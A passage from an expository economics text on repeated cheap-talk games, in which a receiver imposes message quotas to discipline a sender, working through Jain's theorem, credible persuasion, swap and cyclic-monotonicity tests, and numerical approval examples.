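Two of the theorem's assumptions do not fit a sender and receiver. Jackson and Sonnenschein assume that something enforces the quota and that each person's payoff depends only on that person's own preferences, whereas the receiver's payoff depends on facts that only the sender knows. They note that an approximately truthful equilibrium still exists in such cases, but that there may also be equilibria that are far from truthful. The approval example has such an equilibrium, since the players can always babble.

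### A quota in the laboratory

In *Mechanisms for Efficient Voting with Private Information about Preferences*, Engelmann and Grimm (2008) tested a quota of this kind on students at Royal Holloway in England. In each of 40 periods, two players disagreed about which version of a joint project to choose. Each player's preferred version would earn him either 60 or 30 pence, with equal probability, and only he knew which. Both then claimed a strong or a weak preference. The stronger claim won, and the computer broke ties at random.

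When players met a new random partner each time, the great majority exaggerated. In another condition, partners still changed, but the software let each player claim a strong preference at most 20 times in the 40 periods. Under this quota, players captured nearly all of the achievable gains. The condition had only 24 subjects, in three independent groups, but the result suggests that people need little instruction to use a quota sensibly.

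Engelmann and Grimm also tested whether pairs who stayed together would develop a quota of their own. Neither player could tell whether a particular claim was true, so each could only react to how often his partner claimed a strong preference, for example by starting to exaggerate after seeing too many strong claims in the last few periods. Honesty and efficiency rose significantly only in groups where people could choose their partners, not in fixed pairs. Control treatments suggested that the players had more trouble agreeing implicitly on a quota than dealing with the ambiguous evidence. Wilson and Vespa's pairs similarly failed to agree on how to split the gains from honest advice. In practice, then, somebody should probably announce the quota.

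### What a quota leaves the sender free to do

A quota fixes how often the sender can use each message but not what she uses it for. Jain compares her to a professor whose university requires exactly 10 percent of students to get an A, 20 percent a B, and so on. The professor can still give the As to the wrong students.

*Partial commitment* is a one-period version of this situation. Let $\lambda(m)$ be the fixed share of message $m$ and $p_m$ the receiver's belief after hearing it. As in Bayesian persuasion, these beliefs must average to the prior when weighted by the shares. An equilibrium has to meet two conditions:

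- The receiver's action $a_m$ is the best one for him at the belief $p_m$.
- The sender cannot gain by switching to another reporting rule with the same shares. If $\tilde p_m(s)$ is the frequency of state $s$ among the cases in which the other rule sends $m$, then

$$\sum_m \lambda(m)\sum_s p_m(s)\,u_S(s,a_m)\;\ge\;\sum_m \lambda(m)\sum_s \tilde p_m(s)\,u_S(s,a_m).$$

The receiver's actions are the same on both sides because he cannot see that she has switched.

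Lin and Liu (2022) introduced a closely related condition in *Credible Persuasion*. They observe that outsiders can rarely check how a university grades or how an agency rates bonds, but can often see the overall distribution of grades or ratings. They call a reporting rule *credible* if the sender cannot profit from any change that leaves this distribution the same. In their model the sender chooses the distribution, while Jain takes it as given and shows how the receiver can hold her to it.

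Lin and Liu give an example much like the approval example, in which a school gets 2 for each strong student an employer hires and 1 for each weak one. Thirty percent of the students are strong, and the employer hires anyone who is at least 50 percent likely to be strong. The school's best binding rule passes all the strong students and 3/7 of the weak ones, so 60 percent pass. To tamper with this rule undetected, the school would have to fail some strong students and pass as many weak ones in their place. It would lose 1 per swap, so the rule is credible. A used-car seller who would rather keep her good cars gains from such swaps, and Lin and Liu show that nothing she says is credible.

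Under partial commitment, which fixes the share of each message, the sender does at least as well as under cheap talk and no better than under full commitment. Fixing the shares leaves her fewer ways to deviate, so every cheap-talk equilibrium remains an equilibrium. If her payoff is state-independent, she gets exactly her full-commitment payoff, because rearranging her reports does not change how often the receiver takes each action.

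### How the receiver applies the quota

In a repeated relationship, the receiver imposes the fixed shares himself:

1. Choose the share of each message, for example half "good" and half "bad".
2. Choose a block length $N$ that makes every quota $N\lambda(m)$ a whole number.
3. Act on each message as usual until its quota for the block runs out.
4. From then on, treat that message as another one whose quota has not run out. If there are several, pick one at random, with probabilities proportional to the remaining quotas.
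5. Reset the counts and begin the next block.

Suppose a block has ten items and the quota for "good" is five. The sender reports honestly, and the items are good, bad, good, good, bad, good, good, bad, good and bad. The seventh item uses up the quota. When the sender calls the ninth item good, the receiver treats the message as "bad" and rejects the item. By the end of the block, the receiver has approved five items, rejected five and overridden one true report.

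He would also have approved exactly five items if she had called all ten good. She cannot see that he is counting, but if she expects him to count, she gains nothing from extra reports of "good". The arrangement therefore depends on her confidence that he will reject the ninth item even though he believes it is good.

### What the theorem guarantees

Jain's results use *uniform equilibrium*. A pair of average payoffs qualifies if, for any margin $\varepsilon > 0$, there are a pair of strategies and a discount factor $\delta_0 < 1$ such that, whenever the players' discount factor is at least $\delta_0$,

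- the strategies give both players payoffs within $\varepsilon$ of the target, and
- neither player can raise his or her average payoff by more than $\varepsilon$ by switching to another strategy.

The same strategies have to work at every discount factor above $\delta_0$, so the players do not need to know exactly how patient they are.

In Theorem 1, Jain takes the long-run frequency of each state as the prior in the one-period game and states that every equilibrium payoff of that game under partial commitment is a uniform equilibrium payoff of the repeated relationship. Any average of such payoffs for different quotas is also a uniform equilibrium payoff, because the players can use different quotas in different stretches of time.

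The proof uses long blocks so that, by the law of large numbers, a sender who follows the planned rule sends each message about as often as its quota requires. The receiver therefore rarely overrides her, and both payoffs are near the target.

If the sender deviates from the planned reporting rule, the receiver still uses each message exactly $N\lambda(m)$ times per block. Her deviation therefore has the same effect as some one-period reporting rule with the same message shares. Under the second condition of partial commitment, no such rule earns her more than the planned one.

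The sender cannot observe the receiver, who wants to take the best action for the current period every time. Under the quota, the receiver already does this except when he overrides a message, which is rare in a long block, so he can gain only a little on average by deviating.

Jain also shows, in Proposition 2, that no further payoffs are possible when each period's state is independent of the others. As in Renault and colleagues' converse, no statistical test can detect a sender who rearranges her reports while keeping their frequencies the same, so she will do it whenever that raises her payoff.

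In the approval example, the two results together show that the uniform equilibrium payoffs form a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 1/2) and (7/6, 0), which correspond to babbling, honesty and the best binding rule. The pair (1/2, 1/4), which gives each side the most it can get under perfect Bayesian equilibrium, is the midpoint of the edge between babbling and honesty.

### The think tank

Jain illustrates the theorem with a think tank that advises a lawmaker on two possible reforms. Exactly one is good, and each is equally likely to be the good one. Whichever reform is good, the think tank gets 2 if the lawmaker adopts reform 2, but only 1 if he adopts reform 1 and nothing if he adopts neither. The lawmaker gets 4 from the good reform, 0 from the bad one and 3 from leaving things as they are, so he adopts a reform only if he is at least 75 percent sure it is good. These payoffs are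 the same as those of the broker and her client, except for the 3 the lawmaker gets from doing nothing.

| Arrangement | Think tank | Lawmaker |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 0 | 3 |
| Best one-shot cheap talk | 1 | at most 3⅓ |
| Equal quotas, honest reports | 3/2 | 4 |
| One-third reform 1, two-thirds reform 2 | 5/3 | 3⅓ |

With equal quotas, the think tank recommends each reform half the time and earns an average of 3/2. Swapping some recommendations would gain it nothing, because the lawmaker would still adopt each reform equally often. With quotas of 1/3 and 2/3, the think tank can use the broker's best binding rule, with reform 2 in place of fund A, and earn its full commitment payoff of 5/3.

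The unequal quotas give the think tank 2/3 more than cheap talk does, while the lawmaker does no better than he could in a single conversation. Equal quotas benefit both.

The think tank's indifference makes this equilibrium fragile, because with discounting it prefers to use up its favourable reports early. Suppose a block has 300 decisions and the think tank's discount factor is 0.9999. It can raise its average payoff by about 0.003 if it recommends reform 2 for the first 200 decisions and reform 1 for the last 100, regardless of the facts. A gain that small doesn't rule out a uniform equilibrium. But if the lawmaker only counts recommendations, he then adopts reforms that are as likely to be bad as good, and his average payoff drops from 3⅓ to 2.

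The theorem thus shows that such a sender can gain almost nothing from misreporting, but not that she will report as planned. In practice, a lawmaker would become suspicious well before the 200th identical recommendation, and shorter blocks would limit the damage. The approval sender is a safer case, because her payoff falls by 1 for each pair of reports she swaps.

### Who sets the quota

In the approval example, the quota for "good" determines how the sender and receiver share the gains. If the sender uses her quota on good items first, the average payoffs, ignoring the effects of chance, are as follows.

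| "Good" reports the receiver acts on, per 100 items | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 55 | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| 60 | 1.10 | 0.20 |
| 66⅔ | 1.17 | 0 |
| 70 | 0 | 0 |

A receiver who chooses the quota will set it at 50 out of 100, which makes the sender honest, while a sender who chooses it will set it at two-thirds. Between these two levels, every extra "good" report goes to a bad item. If the quota is above two-thirds, the receiver does better to reject every item the sender calls good, because too few of them are. With a quota of 70, for example, at most 50 of the 70 items, or 71 percent, can really be good.

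The players could also compromise by alternating between blocks with a quota of 1/2 and blocks with a quota of 2/3. The sender would average 13/12 and the receiver 1/4, the same as with a constant quota of 7/12.

To set the quota well, the receiver has to know what share of items are good. Suppose he believes half are good, but only 40 percent are. With a quota of 50 per hundred items, he approves the 40 good ones and ten bad ones. His average payoff is 0.1, compared with 0.4 under a quota of 40, while the sender gets 0.9 instead of 0.8. If fewer than 37.5 percent of items are good, the quota of 50 leaves him worse off than ignoring the sender would.

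The sender wants the receiver to overestimate the share of good items. Engelmann and Grimm warn of the same problem in negotiations, where a party can claim to care a lot about almost everything in order to get a more generous budget. The receiver should estimate that share from another source, such as an occasional audit or the record of similar items that someone else assessed.

The receiver may not need to know much else about the sender. *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (2023) studies a receiver who decides in advance how often he will take each action, whatever evidence the sender provides, and then matches the actions to the evidence as well as he can. It shows that such a rule can be optimal even when he is unsure what the sender wants and what evidence she can produce. However, this receiver can bind himself to his rule, while Jain's receiver has to keep to it voluntarily.

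### What chance costs

Even an honest sender will sometimes exceed her quota because the number of good items varies from block to block. If a block of 100 contains 54 good items, the receiver rejects the last four of them. If it contains 46, the "bad" messages run out and he approves the last four bad items.

The number of reports he overrides is the difference between the number of good items and half the block length. When items are independent, its average is approximately

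$$\sqrt{\frac{N}{2\pi}},$$

which is about 4 for a block of 100 and about 40 for a block of 10,000. The number of overridden reports grows with the square root of the block length, so their share of the total shrinks.

| Block length | Reports overridden | Share of reports | Sender's average payoff | Receiver's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 4% | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 13 | 1.3% | 0.994 | 0.475 |
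| 10,000 | 40 | 0.4% | 0.998 | 0.492 |

Most of the loss falls on the receiver. On average, half of the overrides make him reject a good item, which lowers his payoff by 1 and the sender's by 2. The other half make him approve a bad item, which lowers his payoff by 3 but raises hers by 1. In a block of 100, the overrides therefore lower his total payoff by about 8 and hers by about 2.

With a quota of two-thirds, the receiver has no gains to offset this loss. If the blocks have 300 items and the sender follows her best binding rule, his payoff averages about −0.03, slightly less than he would get by ignoring her. She can make up for the loss by accepting a quota a little below two-thirds, so that she passes off somewhat fewer bad items as good.

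Longer blocks reduce the overrides but require more patience from the sender. Suppose the first item in a block of 100 is bad. If she calls it good, she gets 1 immediately but loses one approval near the end of the block. That approval is about equally likely to be for a good item or a bad one, so it is worth 3/2 on average, but she has to wait more than 90 periods for it. She prefers to tell the truth only if her discount factor is above about 0.996. In a block of 10,000 items, the threshold is about 0.99996. This is why Jain's proof fixes the block length first and then determines how patient the players must be.

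### When states persist

The calculations so far assume that each item's quality is independent of the last, but in many relationships quality persists from one item to the next. A receiver who has just heard "good" expects the next item to be good too, and the sender has to take this into account.

Jain allows the state to follow a *pseudo-renewal* chain, which Renault and colleagues' converse also requires. The state stays the same with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise nature draws it afresh from the long-run frequencies. States are independent when $\alpha = 0$. The condition rules out a project that must pass through a middle stage before reaching the final one.

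Suppose the last message was $m'$, which left the receiver with belief $p_{m'}$. Before the next message, his belief moves part of the way back to the long-run frequencies $\mu$:

$$q_{m'} = \alpha\,p_{m'} + (1-\alpha)\,\mu.$$

The sender then chooses her next message so that his belief after hearing it is again one of the target beliefs. In state $s$, she sends message $m$ with probability

$$\frac{p_m(s)}{q_{m'}(s)}\Big[(1-\alpha)\lambda(m)+\alpha\,\mathbf 1\{m=m'\}\Big].$$

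The expression in square brackets is the overall chance that $m$ follows $m'$. It includes an extra $\alpha$ when $m = m'$, so the sender's messages persist just as the states do. To choose each message, she needs only the current state and her previous message.

In the approval example, let $\alpha$ be 1/2, so three items in four have the same quality as the one before. Honest reporting needs no adjustment, but the best binding rule does. After a "good", the receiver starts the next period 62.5 percent sure that the item is good, and the sender can pass off 5/9 of the bad items as good. After a "bad", he is 25 percent sure, and she can pass off 1/9 of them. In both cases, his belief after the next "good" is 75 percent. Over the whole relationship, she still passes off a third of the bad items and earns 7/6.

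To let the players switch between quotas, Jain inserts a short stretch of babbling before each switch. The receiver's belief drifts back to the long-run frequencies during the babbling, so the new quota can start afresh.

The pseudo-renewal condition is sufficient for the construction but not necessary. The construction works for any chain in which each target belief, after one period of drift, is still an average of the target beliefs, and the resulting pattern of messages keeps the intended shares. Honest reporting meets these conditions for every chain, because its target beliefs are certainties and any belief is an average of certainties. A receiver who wants only honest reports can therefore apply a quota without checking whether the chain is pseudo-renewal.

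Persistence also lets the receiver check more, such as how often one message follows another. The converse in Proposition 2 then fails, and Jain gives an example in which such checks support payoffs that simple quotas cannot.

However, persistence makes quotas less accurate. Good items tend to come in runs, so their number varies more from block to block. With $\alpha = 1/2$, the receiver overrides about 7 honest reports in a block of 100, compared with 4 when the items are independent. To bring the share of overridden reports back to 4 percent, he would need blocks of about 300 items.

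## Deciding whether the receiver will keep to the quota

A quota restrains the sender only if the receiver applies it, and the sender never sees whether he does. Kuvalekar and colleagues conclude that repetition without feedback can never restore commitment, while Jain finds that it partly can. Their theorems are compatible, but the two analyses differ on what a receiver will do in the few periods when the quota requires him to override a report he believes.

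### Two standards of rationality

Kuvalekar and colleagues use perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which an unobserved receiver does what is best for him today after every message, so he cannot follow a quota that tells him to do otherwise. Jain uses uniform equilibrium, which allows the receiver to follow the quota as long as ignoring it would add very little to his average payoff. Jain points out that neither standard implies the other, because uniform equilibrium requires the same strategies to work at every discount factor above some level, while perfect Bayesian equilibrium applies at a single discount factor.

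In the approval example, the quota makes the receiver do two things he would rather not do. When the "bad" quota is used up, he has to approve an item that the sender has just called bad, and he expects to lose 3. When the "good" quota is used up, he has to reject an item that would have earned him 1. By ignoring the quota, he could gain about 0.08 per item in a block of 100 items, but only 0.008 per item in a block of 10,000. However long the block is, he still expects to lose 3 each time he has to approve a bad item. That loss matters for perfect Bayesian equilibrium, whereas uniform equilibrium depends only on the average gain per item.

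Jain's proof also limits how often the receiver can act against his own judgement. If the margin is $\varepsilon$, the periods in which he knowingly gives up at least $\eta$ make up at most $\varepsilon/\eta$ of the discounted relationship. With a margin of 0.01, the periods in which he gives up at least 3 make up at most 1/300 of it.

### What happens if he gives in

A block of two items shows why such rare departures matter. Suppose the quotas are one "good" and one "bad". If the sender calls the first item good, the receiver approves it and rejects the second. If she calls it bad, he rejects it and must approve the second whatever she says. A sender whose first item is bad can therefore give up a payoff of 1 today for a later approval worth 3/2 on average, so she tells the truth if she is patient.

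Now suppose the sender expects the receiver to do whatever is best for him. She would call the second item good whether or not it is, so he would reject it. She then gains nothing by admitting that the first item is bad, so she calls that one good too. He expects this and rejects both.

The same reasoning applies to every earlier item in a block of any length, back to the first. Because the counts reset, the sender's messages in one block don't affect the next, so only babbling remains. With an exactly rational receiver, the players can do better only by making future trust depend on the sender's messages. The sender then gets at most 1/2 and the receiver at most 1/4.

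The forced rejections do less damage than the forced approvals. Once the "good" quota is used up, nothing the sender says can influence a receiver who keeps to the rule, so she may as well stop reporting until the next block. Without a report, he thinks the item is good with probability 1/2 and would choose to reject it anyway. Stopping the reports doesn't solve the problem of forced approvals, because he then loses 1 per item on average, while if she keeps reporting, he knowingly loses 3 on each bad item.

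If she keeps reporting honestly after the "good" quota has run out, both players will want to waive the quota, since rejecting a good item lowers her payoff by 2 and his by 1. Kivinen and Kuzmics find that this kind of renegotiation rules out outcomes close to the receiver's best, and honest reporting under a quota of one half is such an outcome. Players in their model can see what happened in earlier periods, so the result does not carry over directly, but the players here have the same temptation to renegotiate.

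### How confident the sender must be

Since the sender cannot see what the receiver does, her behaviour depends on what she believes about him. If she calls a bad item good early in a block, she gains 1. If he is keeping to the quota, she also loses a later approval worth 3/2 on average. If he has stopped counting and simply follows her reports, she loses nothing. Let $z$ be the probability she gives to his keeping to the quota. Leaving discounting aside, she tells the truth if

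$$\tfrac32\,z \ge 1, \qquad\text{or}\qquad z \ge \tfrac23 .$$

More generally, if approval of a bad item is worth $h$ to her and approval of a good one is worth 2, she needs $z$ to be at least $2h/(2+h)$. This threshold is 40 percent when $h$ is 0.5 and 86 percent when it is 1.5. When $h$ reaches 2, her payoff no longer depends on the state, and she has to be certain. Under a quota, such a sender earns the same however she arranges her reports, so any doubt that the receiver is still counting is enough to make her exaggerate. Jain's most striking result, that this sender can earn her full commitment payoff, is therefore the one that depends most on her confidence in the receiver.

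### A cap on approvals

An exact quota fixes the numbers of approvals and rejections. The receiver might prefer a cap, under which he approves at most 50 items in every 100 and never has to approve an item that the sender calls bad.

If the sender is patient, replacing the exact quota with a cap changes little. If only 46 items in a block are good, the exact quota makes the receiver approve four bad ones. Under the cap, the sender fills the four leftover places by calling bad items good. She waits until the number of open places equals the number of items left, because a place she saves can always go to a bad item later and might go to a good one. The "bad" quota would have run out at the same moment. Either way, the receiver approves everything from then on, so the payoffs are the same.

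With an exactly rational receiver, the cap unravels just as the quota does. The cap changes what the receiver knows, because he no longer has to approve an item that he has just heard is bad. But he can also keep count, and once there are as many open places as items left, he knows that "good" carries no information and expects to lose 1 by approving. If the sender expects him to stop approving at that point, she will try to use her spare places sooner.

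Setting the number below the expected 50 makes leftover places rarer. The following figures assume that the sender is patient and that the receiver acts on every "good" report while places remain:

| Approvals per 100 items | Blocks with places left over | Bad items approved per block | Sender's average | Receiver's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46% | 2.0 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| 47 | 24% | 0.8 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
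| 45 | 14% | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| 40 | 2% | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The receiver's best cap is 47, slightly below the 50 that would be best if every block contained exactly 50 good items. With a cap of 40, he gives up very little of his payoff and almost never faces a worthless "good" report. The sender also needs less confidence in him. A false "good" now uses up a place that would nearly always have gone to a good item worth 2, so she tells the truth if she thinks there is about an even chance that he is keeping to the cap. However, her average payoff is lower because about ten good items per block go unapproved.

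### A smaller promise from a different person

Jain calls it a natural form of statistical discipline when the receiver holds the sender to account for how often she sends each message. People and organisations do follow simple rules without recalculating the best action every time, and a patient receiver who follows this one loses little. The argument for unravelling takes 100 steps in a block of 100 items, and each step assumes that the other player has worked through all the rest.

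A real receiver might also find the quota easier to enforce than the model suggests. In the model he is certain that the sender follows her plan. Even if she opens with 50 "good" reports in a row, he has to believe them, since an honest sender could have been that lucky. If he instead thinks there is a 1 percent chance that she calls everything good, and her first seven reports are all "good", he will reject the seventh item by his own judgement. But his suspicion would not protect him against a sender who exaggerates only a little.

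On the other reading, the commitment problem has only moved from the sender to the receiver. Because the sender could not promise to report against her interest, the receiver promises to act against his own, where she cannot see what he does. Jain accepts that the discipline would disappear if the receiver always took the action that was best for him at the time. The result therefore assumes that the receiver is willing to forgo that action, and repetition does not create this willingness.

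The quota seems to shift the commitment problem from the sender to the receiver and make it smaller. A sender who promises honesty gives up 1 on every bad item, or 1/2 per item on average. A receiver who promises to keep to a quota gives up 0.08 per item in blocks of 100 and 0.008 in blocks of 10,000. His promise is easier to keep, but the sender can't verify it any better than he could have verified hers. If she doubts him, the players must again rely on the threat of losing future trust.

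### Making the rule believable

The most direct solution is to take the decision away from the receiver. Software can refuse the 51st approval, if he cannot override it and the sender knows this. A fixed budget has the same effect. If a foundation has money for only 50 grants, an applicant's adviser does not need to trust the programme officer to turn down the 51st project. But a budget enforces only a cap. To enforce an exact quota, the system would also have to approve items that everyone believes to be bad, which few organisations would tolerate for drugs or bridges.

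Engelmann and Grimm's voting experiment indirectly supports enforcement, because the quota worked when software applied it, but fixed pairs did not develop a quota of their own.

Publishing the rule is a weaker remedy. The sender then knows what the receiver has promised, and they don't have to agree on a number, but the receiver can still break the rule in private. Publication works better if someone reliable also publishes how many items the receiver approved in each block. Under an exact quota of 50, a receiver who gave in to temptation would end up with a different total, such as 46 or 54, and the sender could respond by babbling from then on.

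That threat is strong enough in the approval example. The sender needs a discount factor of about 0.996 for a block of 100. If the receiver has the same discount factor, the rest of the relationship is worth about 105 to him, which is more than he would lose by approving 34 bad items in a single block, and he will almost never have to approve that many. This calculation covers only one example, and Jain leaves the general case of imperfect feedback to future research.

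If even the total must stay secret for a while, the receiver could seal a record of each decision as he makes it and open the records when the block ends. This adapts the hidden draw in *Persuasion for the Long-Run*, which binds the sender, to bind the receiver.

The sender could also observe each decision. The receiver would then risk losing the sender's future advice by breaking the quota, as in the arrangements with observed actions. Jain notes that the quota strategies remain a uniform equilibrium with full feedback, so the players could keep the same quota.

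### Which relationships suit each reading

Approximate rationality is a reasonable assumption for an office that handles hundreds of similar items under a standing rule. The official who applies the quota usually does not personally bear the loss from a bad approval, and may get into more trouble for breaking the rule than for following it. No single item matters much, and other people in the office can see whether the official is keeping count.

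It is safer to assume exact rationality when the receiver decides in private about his own money or health, as the investor and the patient in Jain's examples do. A patient who believes he needs a drug will take it even if his doctor has already prescribed three others this year. If the doctor knows this, a quota gives her no reason to prescribe more carefully. Such a patient should expect no more from the relationship than Kuvalekar and colleagues' result allows, unless he can check some of the advice.

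A receiver can usually tell whether he will keep to an exact quota by imagining the end of a month with few good items. The sender, whom he trusts, tells him that an item is bad, but the quota requires him to approve it. If he would refuse, he should not rely on an exact quota, and he should set any cap on approvals low enough that it is usually reached.

### How long the relationship has to last

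Jain's theorem takes its limits in a particular order. One first chooses the margin $\varepsilon$, then a block long enough to keep the receiver's temptation below it, and then a discount factor high enough for a block of that length. In the approval example, the receiver can gain about $0.8/\sqrt N$ per item by ignoring a quota in blocks of $N$ items. The margin therefore determines how long the blocks must be, and their length determines how patient the sender must be to report honestly from the first item:

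| Margin per item | Block length | Sender's discount factor | Length of one block at 250 items a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 64 | 0.993 | 3 months |
| 0.05 | 256 | 0.998 | 1 year |
| 0.01 | 6,400 | 0.99994 | 26 years |

The result depends on the order of the limits. If the discount factor is instead fixed while the margin shrinks towards zero, the receiver has to act on his beliefs at every point the relationship can reach, and the approval sender's best average payoff falls back to 1/2. Any real pair has a fixed degree of patience, so the rate at which payoffs approach the limit, which Meng analyses, matters more for them than the limit itself.

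The theorem's guarantee does not cover short relationships. If the players expect to deal with only ten items, a quota of five gives the receiver about 0.25 per item even if both keep to it, which is half of what he would get from honest reports without a quota. He also has no later blocks in which to make up for a bad one.

The theorem also does not cover cases where one period matters far more than the others, because Jain's model uses the same payoffs in every period. Suppose one item in a block of 100 matters a hundred times as much as the others, and it is bad. If the sender calls it good, she gains 100 and gives up a later approval worth about 3/2, so she will lie however patient she is. The receiver loses 300 if he approves it, but it counts as only one item in the quota. He would do better to leave such an item out of the quota and check for himself whether it is good.

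## Testing which false reports would go unnoticed

Under a quota, the sender still decides which items get which message. In a block of 100 items with a quota of 50, she can call a good item bad and a bad item good without changing the totals. Each swap lowers the receiver's payoff by 4, because he rejects a good item that would have earned him 1 and approves a bad one that loses him 3. Honest reports would earn him 50 over the block, so thirteen swaps leave him worse off than ignoring her, even though the message counts still match the quota.

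Before he relies on a quota, he therefore needs to know whether she would want to make such swaps.

### The swap test

With two states and two actions, a swap exchanges what happens to one good item and one bad one. Honest reporting under a quota survives only if

$$u_S(\text{good},\text{approve})+u_S(\text{bad},\text{reject})\;\ge\;u_S(\text{good},\text{reject})+u_S(\text{bad},\text{approve}).$$

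The left side is the sender's total payoff when actions are matched correctly to items, and the right side is her total when they are swapped. The share of good items does not matter, because every swap involves one good item and one bad one. Rearranged, the inequality requires that approval instead of rejection be worth at least as much to her when the item is good as when it is bad. This is easier to check in practice, since a receiver can often judge it from how the sender is paid.

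He also has to count what she gets from a rejected item. The used-car seller in Lin and Liu's example gets 2 for any car she sells, but an unsold good car is still worth 1 to her. She therefore gains only 1 from selling a good car and 2 from selling a bad one, so she fails the test. Lin and Liu find the same problem in a market where the price depends on what buyers believe. A seller who could commit would reveal the quality of every car to maximise her profit, but buyers who see only how often she sends each message learn nothing useful.

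### Three senders with the same record

Three versions of the approval example differ only in what the sender gains from an approval. The *aligned* sender has the original payoffs, the *indifferent* sender gains the same from any approval, and the *opposed* sender, like the used-car seller, gains more from approvals of bad items.

| Sender | Gain from approval: good item | Gain from approval: bad item | Right pairing | Swapped pairing | Reports to check at a discount factor of 0.95 |
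|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5.3% |
| Indifferent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10.5% |
| Opposed | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 21.1% |

Under a quota, the aligned sender loses 1 on every swap, so honesty is strictly best for her. The indifferent sender earns the same whatever she does. The opposed sender gains 1 on every swap, so she calls every good item bad and every bad item good, and she still says "good" about half the time. Over a block of 100, she earns about 100 instead of 50, and a receiver who trusts her loses about 150.

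Penalizing "good" reports does not help with the opposed sender either. She admits that an item is bad only if she loses at least 2 in future trust by saying "good". With a penalty that large, she won't say "good" about a good item, because its approval is worth only 1 to her. If the penalty is small enough that she says "good" about a good item, she also says it about every bad one. After a "good" report, the receiver then believes the item is good with probability at most 1/2, so he rejects it. The penalty deters senders who gain little from approval, and here those are the senders with good items.

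Checks work because they penalise only false reports. The opposed sender earns 1/2 per period by being honest, so at a discount factor of 0.95 her future honest payoffs are worth 9.5. A lie gains her 2, so the rule for the checking rate requires the receiver to inspect 2/9.5, or about 21 percent, of her reports. He can inspect only items she calls good, which reduces the inspections to about one item in ten. Honest reports then earn him 1/2 per item, and he would get nothing without inspections, so inspecting is worthwhile unless each inspection reduces his payoff by more than 4.75.

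If the sender and receiver can renegotiate after he catches her lying, Kivinen and Kuzmics's condition limits the receiver's payoff to 0.23 per item with the opposed sender, compared with 0.35 with the aligned one. The opposed sender has more to gain from lying, so the receiver has to approve 2 in 11 of the items she admits are bad, which is more than he has to approve with the aligned sender.

### Cycles of relabelling

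With three or more states, testing pairs isn't enough. Suppose a recruiter tells a firm whether each candidate is best at sales, design or accounts, and the firm places the candidate accordingly. The three kinds of candidate are equally common, and the recruiter's fees are as follows.

| Candidate is best at | Placed in sales | Placed in design | Placed in accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 2 | 3 | 0 |
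| Design | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Accounts | 3 | 0 | 2 |

If she swaps the labels of a salesperson and a designer, she earns 3 + 0 instead of 2 + 2. Each of the other two swaps also lowers her earnings by 1. But she can relabel in a circle, sending a salesperson to design, a designer to accounts and an accountant to sales. She then earns 9 instead of 6, and each department receives as many people as before.

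Lin and Liu's general condition, *cyclic monotonicity*, rules out profitable circles of every length. Take any list of states $s_1,\dots,s_n$ and the actions $a_1,\dots,a_n$ that go with them under the reporting rule, and let each state take over the next action in the list, with the last state taking the first action. The rule is credible if and only if, for every such list,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_S(s_i,a_i)\;\ge\;\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_S(s_i,a_{i+1}),\qquad a_{n+1}=a_1.$$

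The condition is necessary because moving everyone one place round a circle leaves the number of people in each place unchanged, so someone who checks only the counts cannot detect the move. It is sufficient because any rearrangement that keeps the counts the same breaks up into separate circles, and if the whole rearrangement is profitable, at least one of those circles must be too. Long circles also break up into shorter ones, so it is enough to check circles no longer than the number of states or the number of messages, whichever is larger.

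When a sender reports every state exactly, this is the same as Renault and colleagues' condition that she must not gain by permuting her reports. Lin and Liu's version also covers rules that send the same message in different states. Under these rules, the sender may be tempted to tell the receiver more than she promised. In one of their examples, the state is high with probability 0.6 and the receiver has four actions. The sender likes the two moderate actions and dislikes the two extreme ones. With no information, he takes a moderate action worth 0.8 to her. If she could commit, she would use two vague messages, one leaving him 25 percent sure that the state is high and the other 75 percent sure. He would still choose moderate actions, and she would get about 0.84.

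But once the receiver responds to the vague messages this way, the sender gains 0.5 each time she moves a high state to the "75 percent" message and a low state to the "25 percent" message. So she would sort the states more accurately than planned. The receiver would expect this and switch to the extreme actions, so she cannot get more than 0.8 from any credible rule.

This cannot happen when the receiver only approves or rejects. Lin and Liu prove that if the receiver and the sender both gain at least as much from approval in the better state as in the worse one, at least one of her best binding rules is credible. The test on pairs is therefore enough for the approval example.

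### The indifferent sender

The indifferent sender passes the swap test only weakly, because swapping her reports would not change her payoff. A quota lets her earn her full commitment payoff, which is 2/3 in this version, but she has no reason of her own to match her "good" reports to the good items.

Barton (2026), in *Purification and Perturbations of Communication and Repeated Games*, argues that a sender whose payoff doesn't depend on the state will not be informative once her preferences are even slightly private. In the main model, the receiver commits to a response to each message and is slightly unsure how much the sender values each outcome. Barton proves that almost every sender then has a single best outcome, which she chooses whatever the state is. The proof uses the fact that the sender's maximum payoff is a convex function of her preferences. She can have two best outcomes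 only where this function has a kink, and a convex function has kinks only on a set of measure zero.

The broker from the earlier sections earns 2 on fund A and 1 on fund B, and she reports honestly if she loses exactly 1 in future trust by recommending A. Suppose her true commission on A is either 2.01 or 1.99, and only she knows which. She always recommends A if it is 2.01 and always recommends B if it is 1.99. The client can't correct the penalty because he doesn't know whether it is too small or too large. Barton gives a similar example of a seller who burns her entire profit to make a recommendation believable. If the buyer knows her profits, he can get anything from his babbling payoff to the full value of her information, but if her profits are private, he gets only the babbling payoff.

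A quota removes part of this difficulty because it fixes the number of approvals, so a constant error in the sender's valuation makes no difference. It does not help if her valuation varies from day to day, as Barton assumes in the repeated version of the model. Suppose approval is worth 1 to her on average, but up to 0.01 more or less on any given day for private reasons unrelated to the item. She will report "good" on the days when approval is worth most to her. This raises her average payoff from 0.5 to only about 0.5025, but her reports no longer contain any information about quality, and a receiver who follows them loses 0.5 per item.

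The think tank's incentive to use up its favourable reports first, described earlier, shrinks as the discount factor approaches 1, but the extra 0.0025 is available at every discount factor. Once the size of the daily variation is fixed, honest reporting is therefore no longer a uniform equilibrium, because a uniform equilibrium requires the possible gain to fall below any chosen margin as the discount factor approaches 1.

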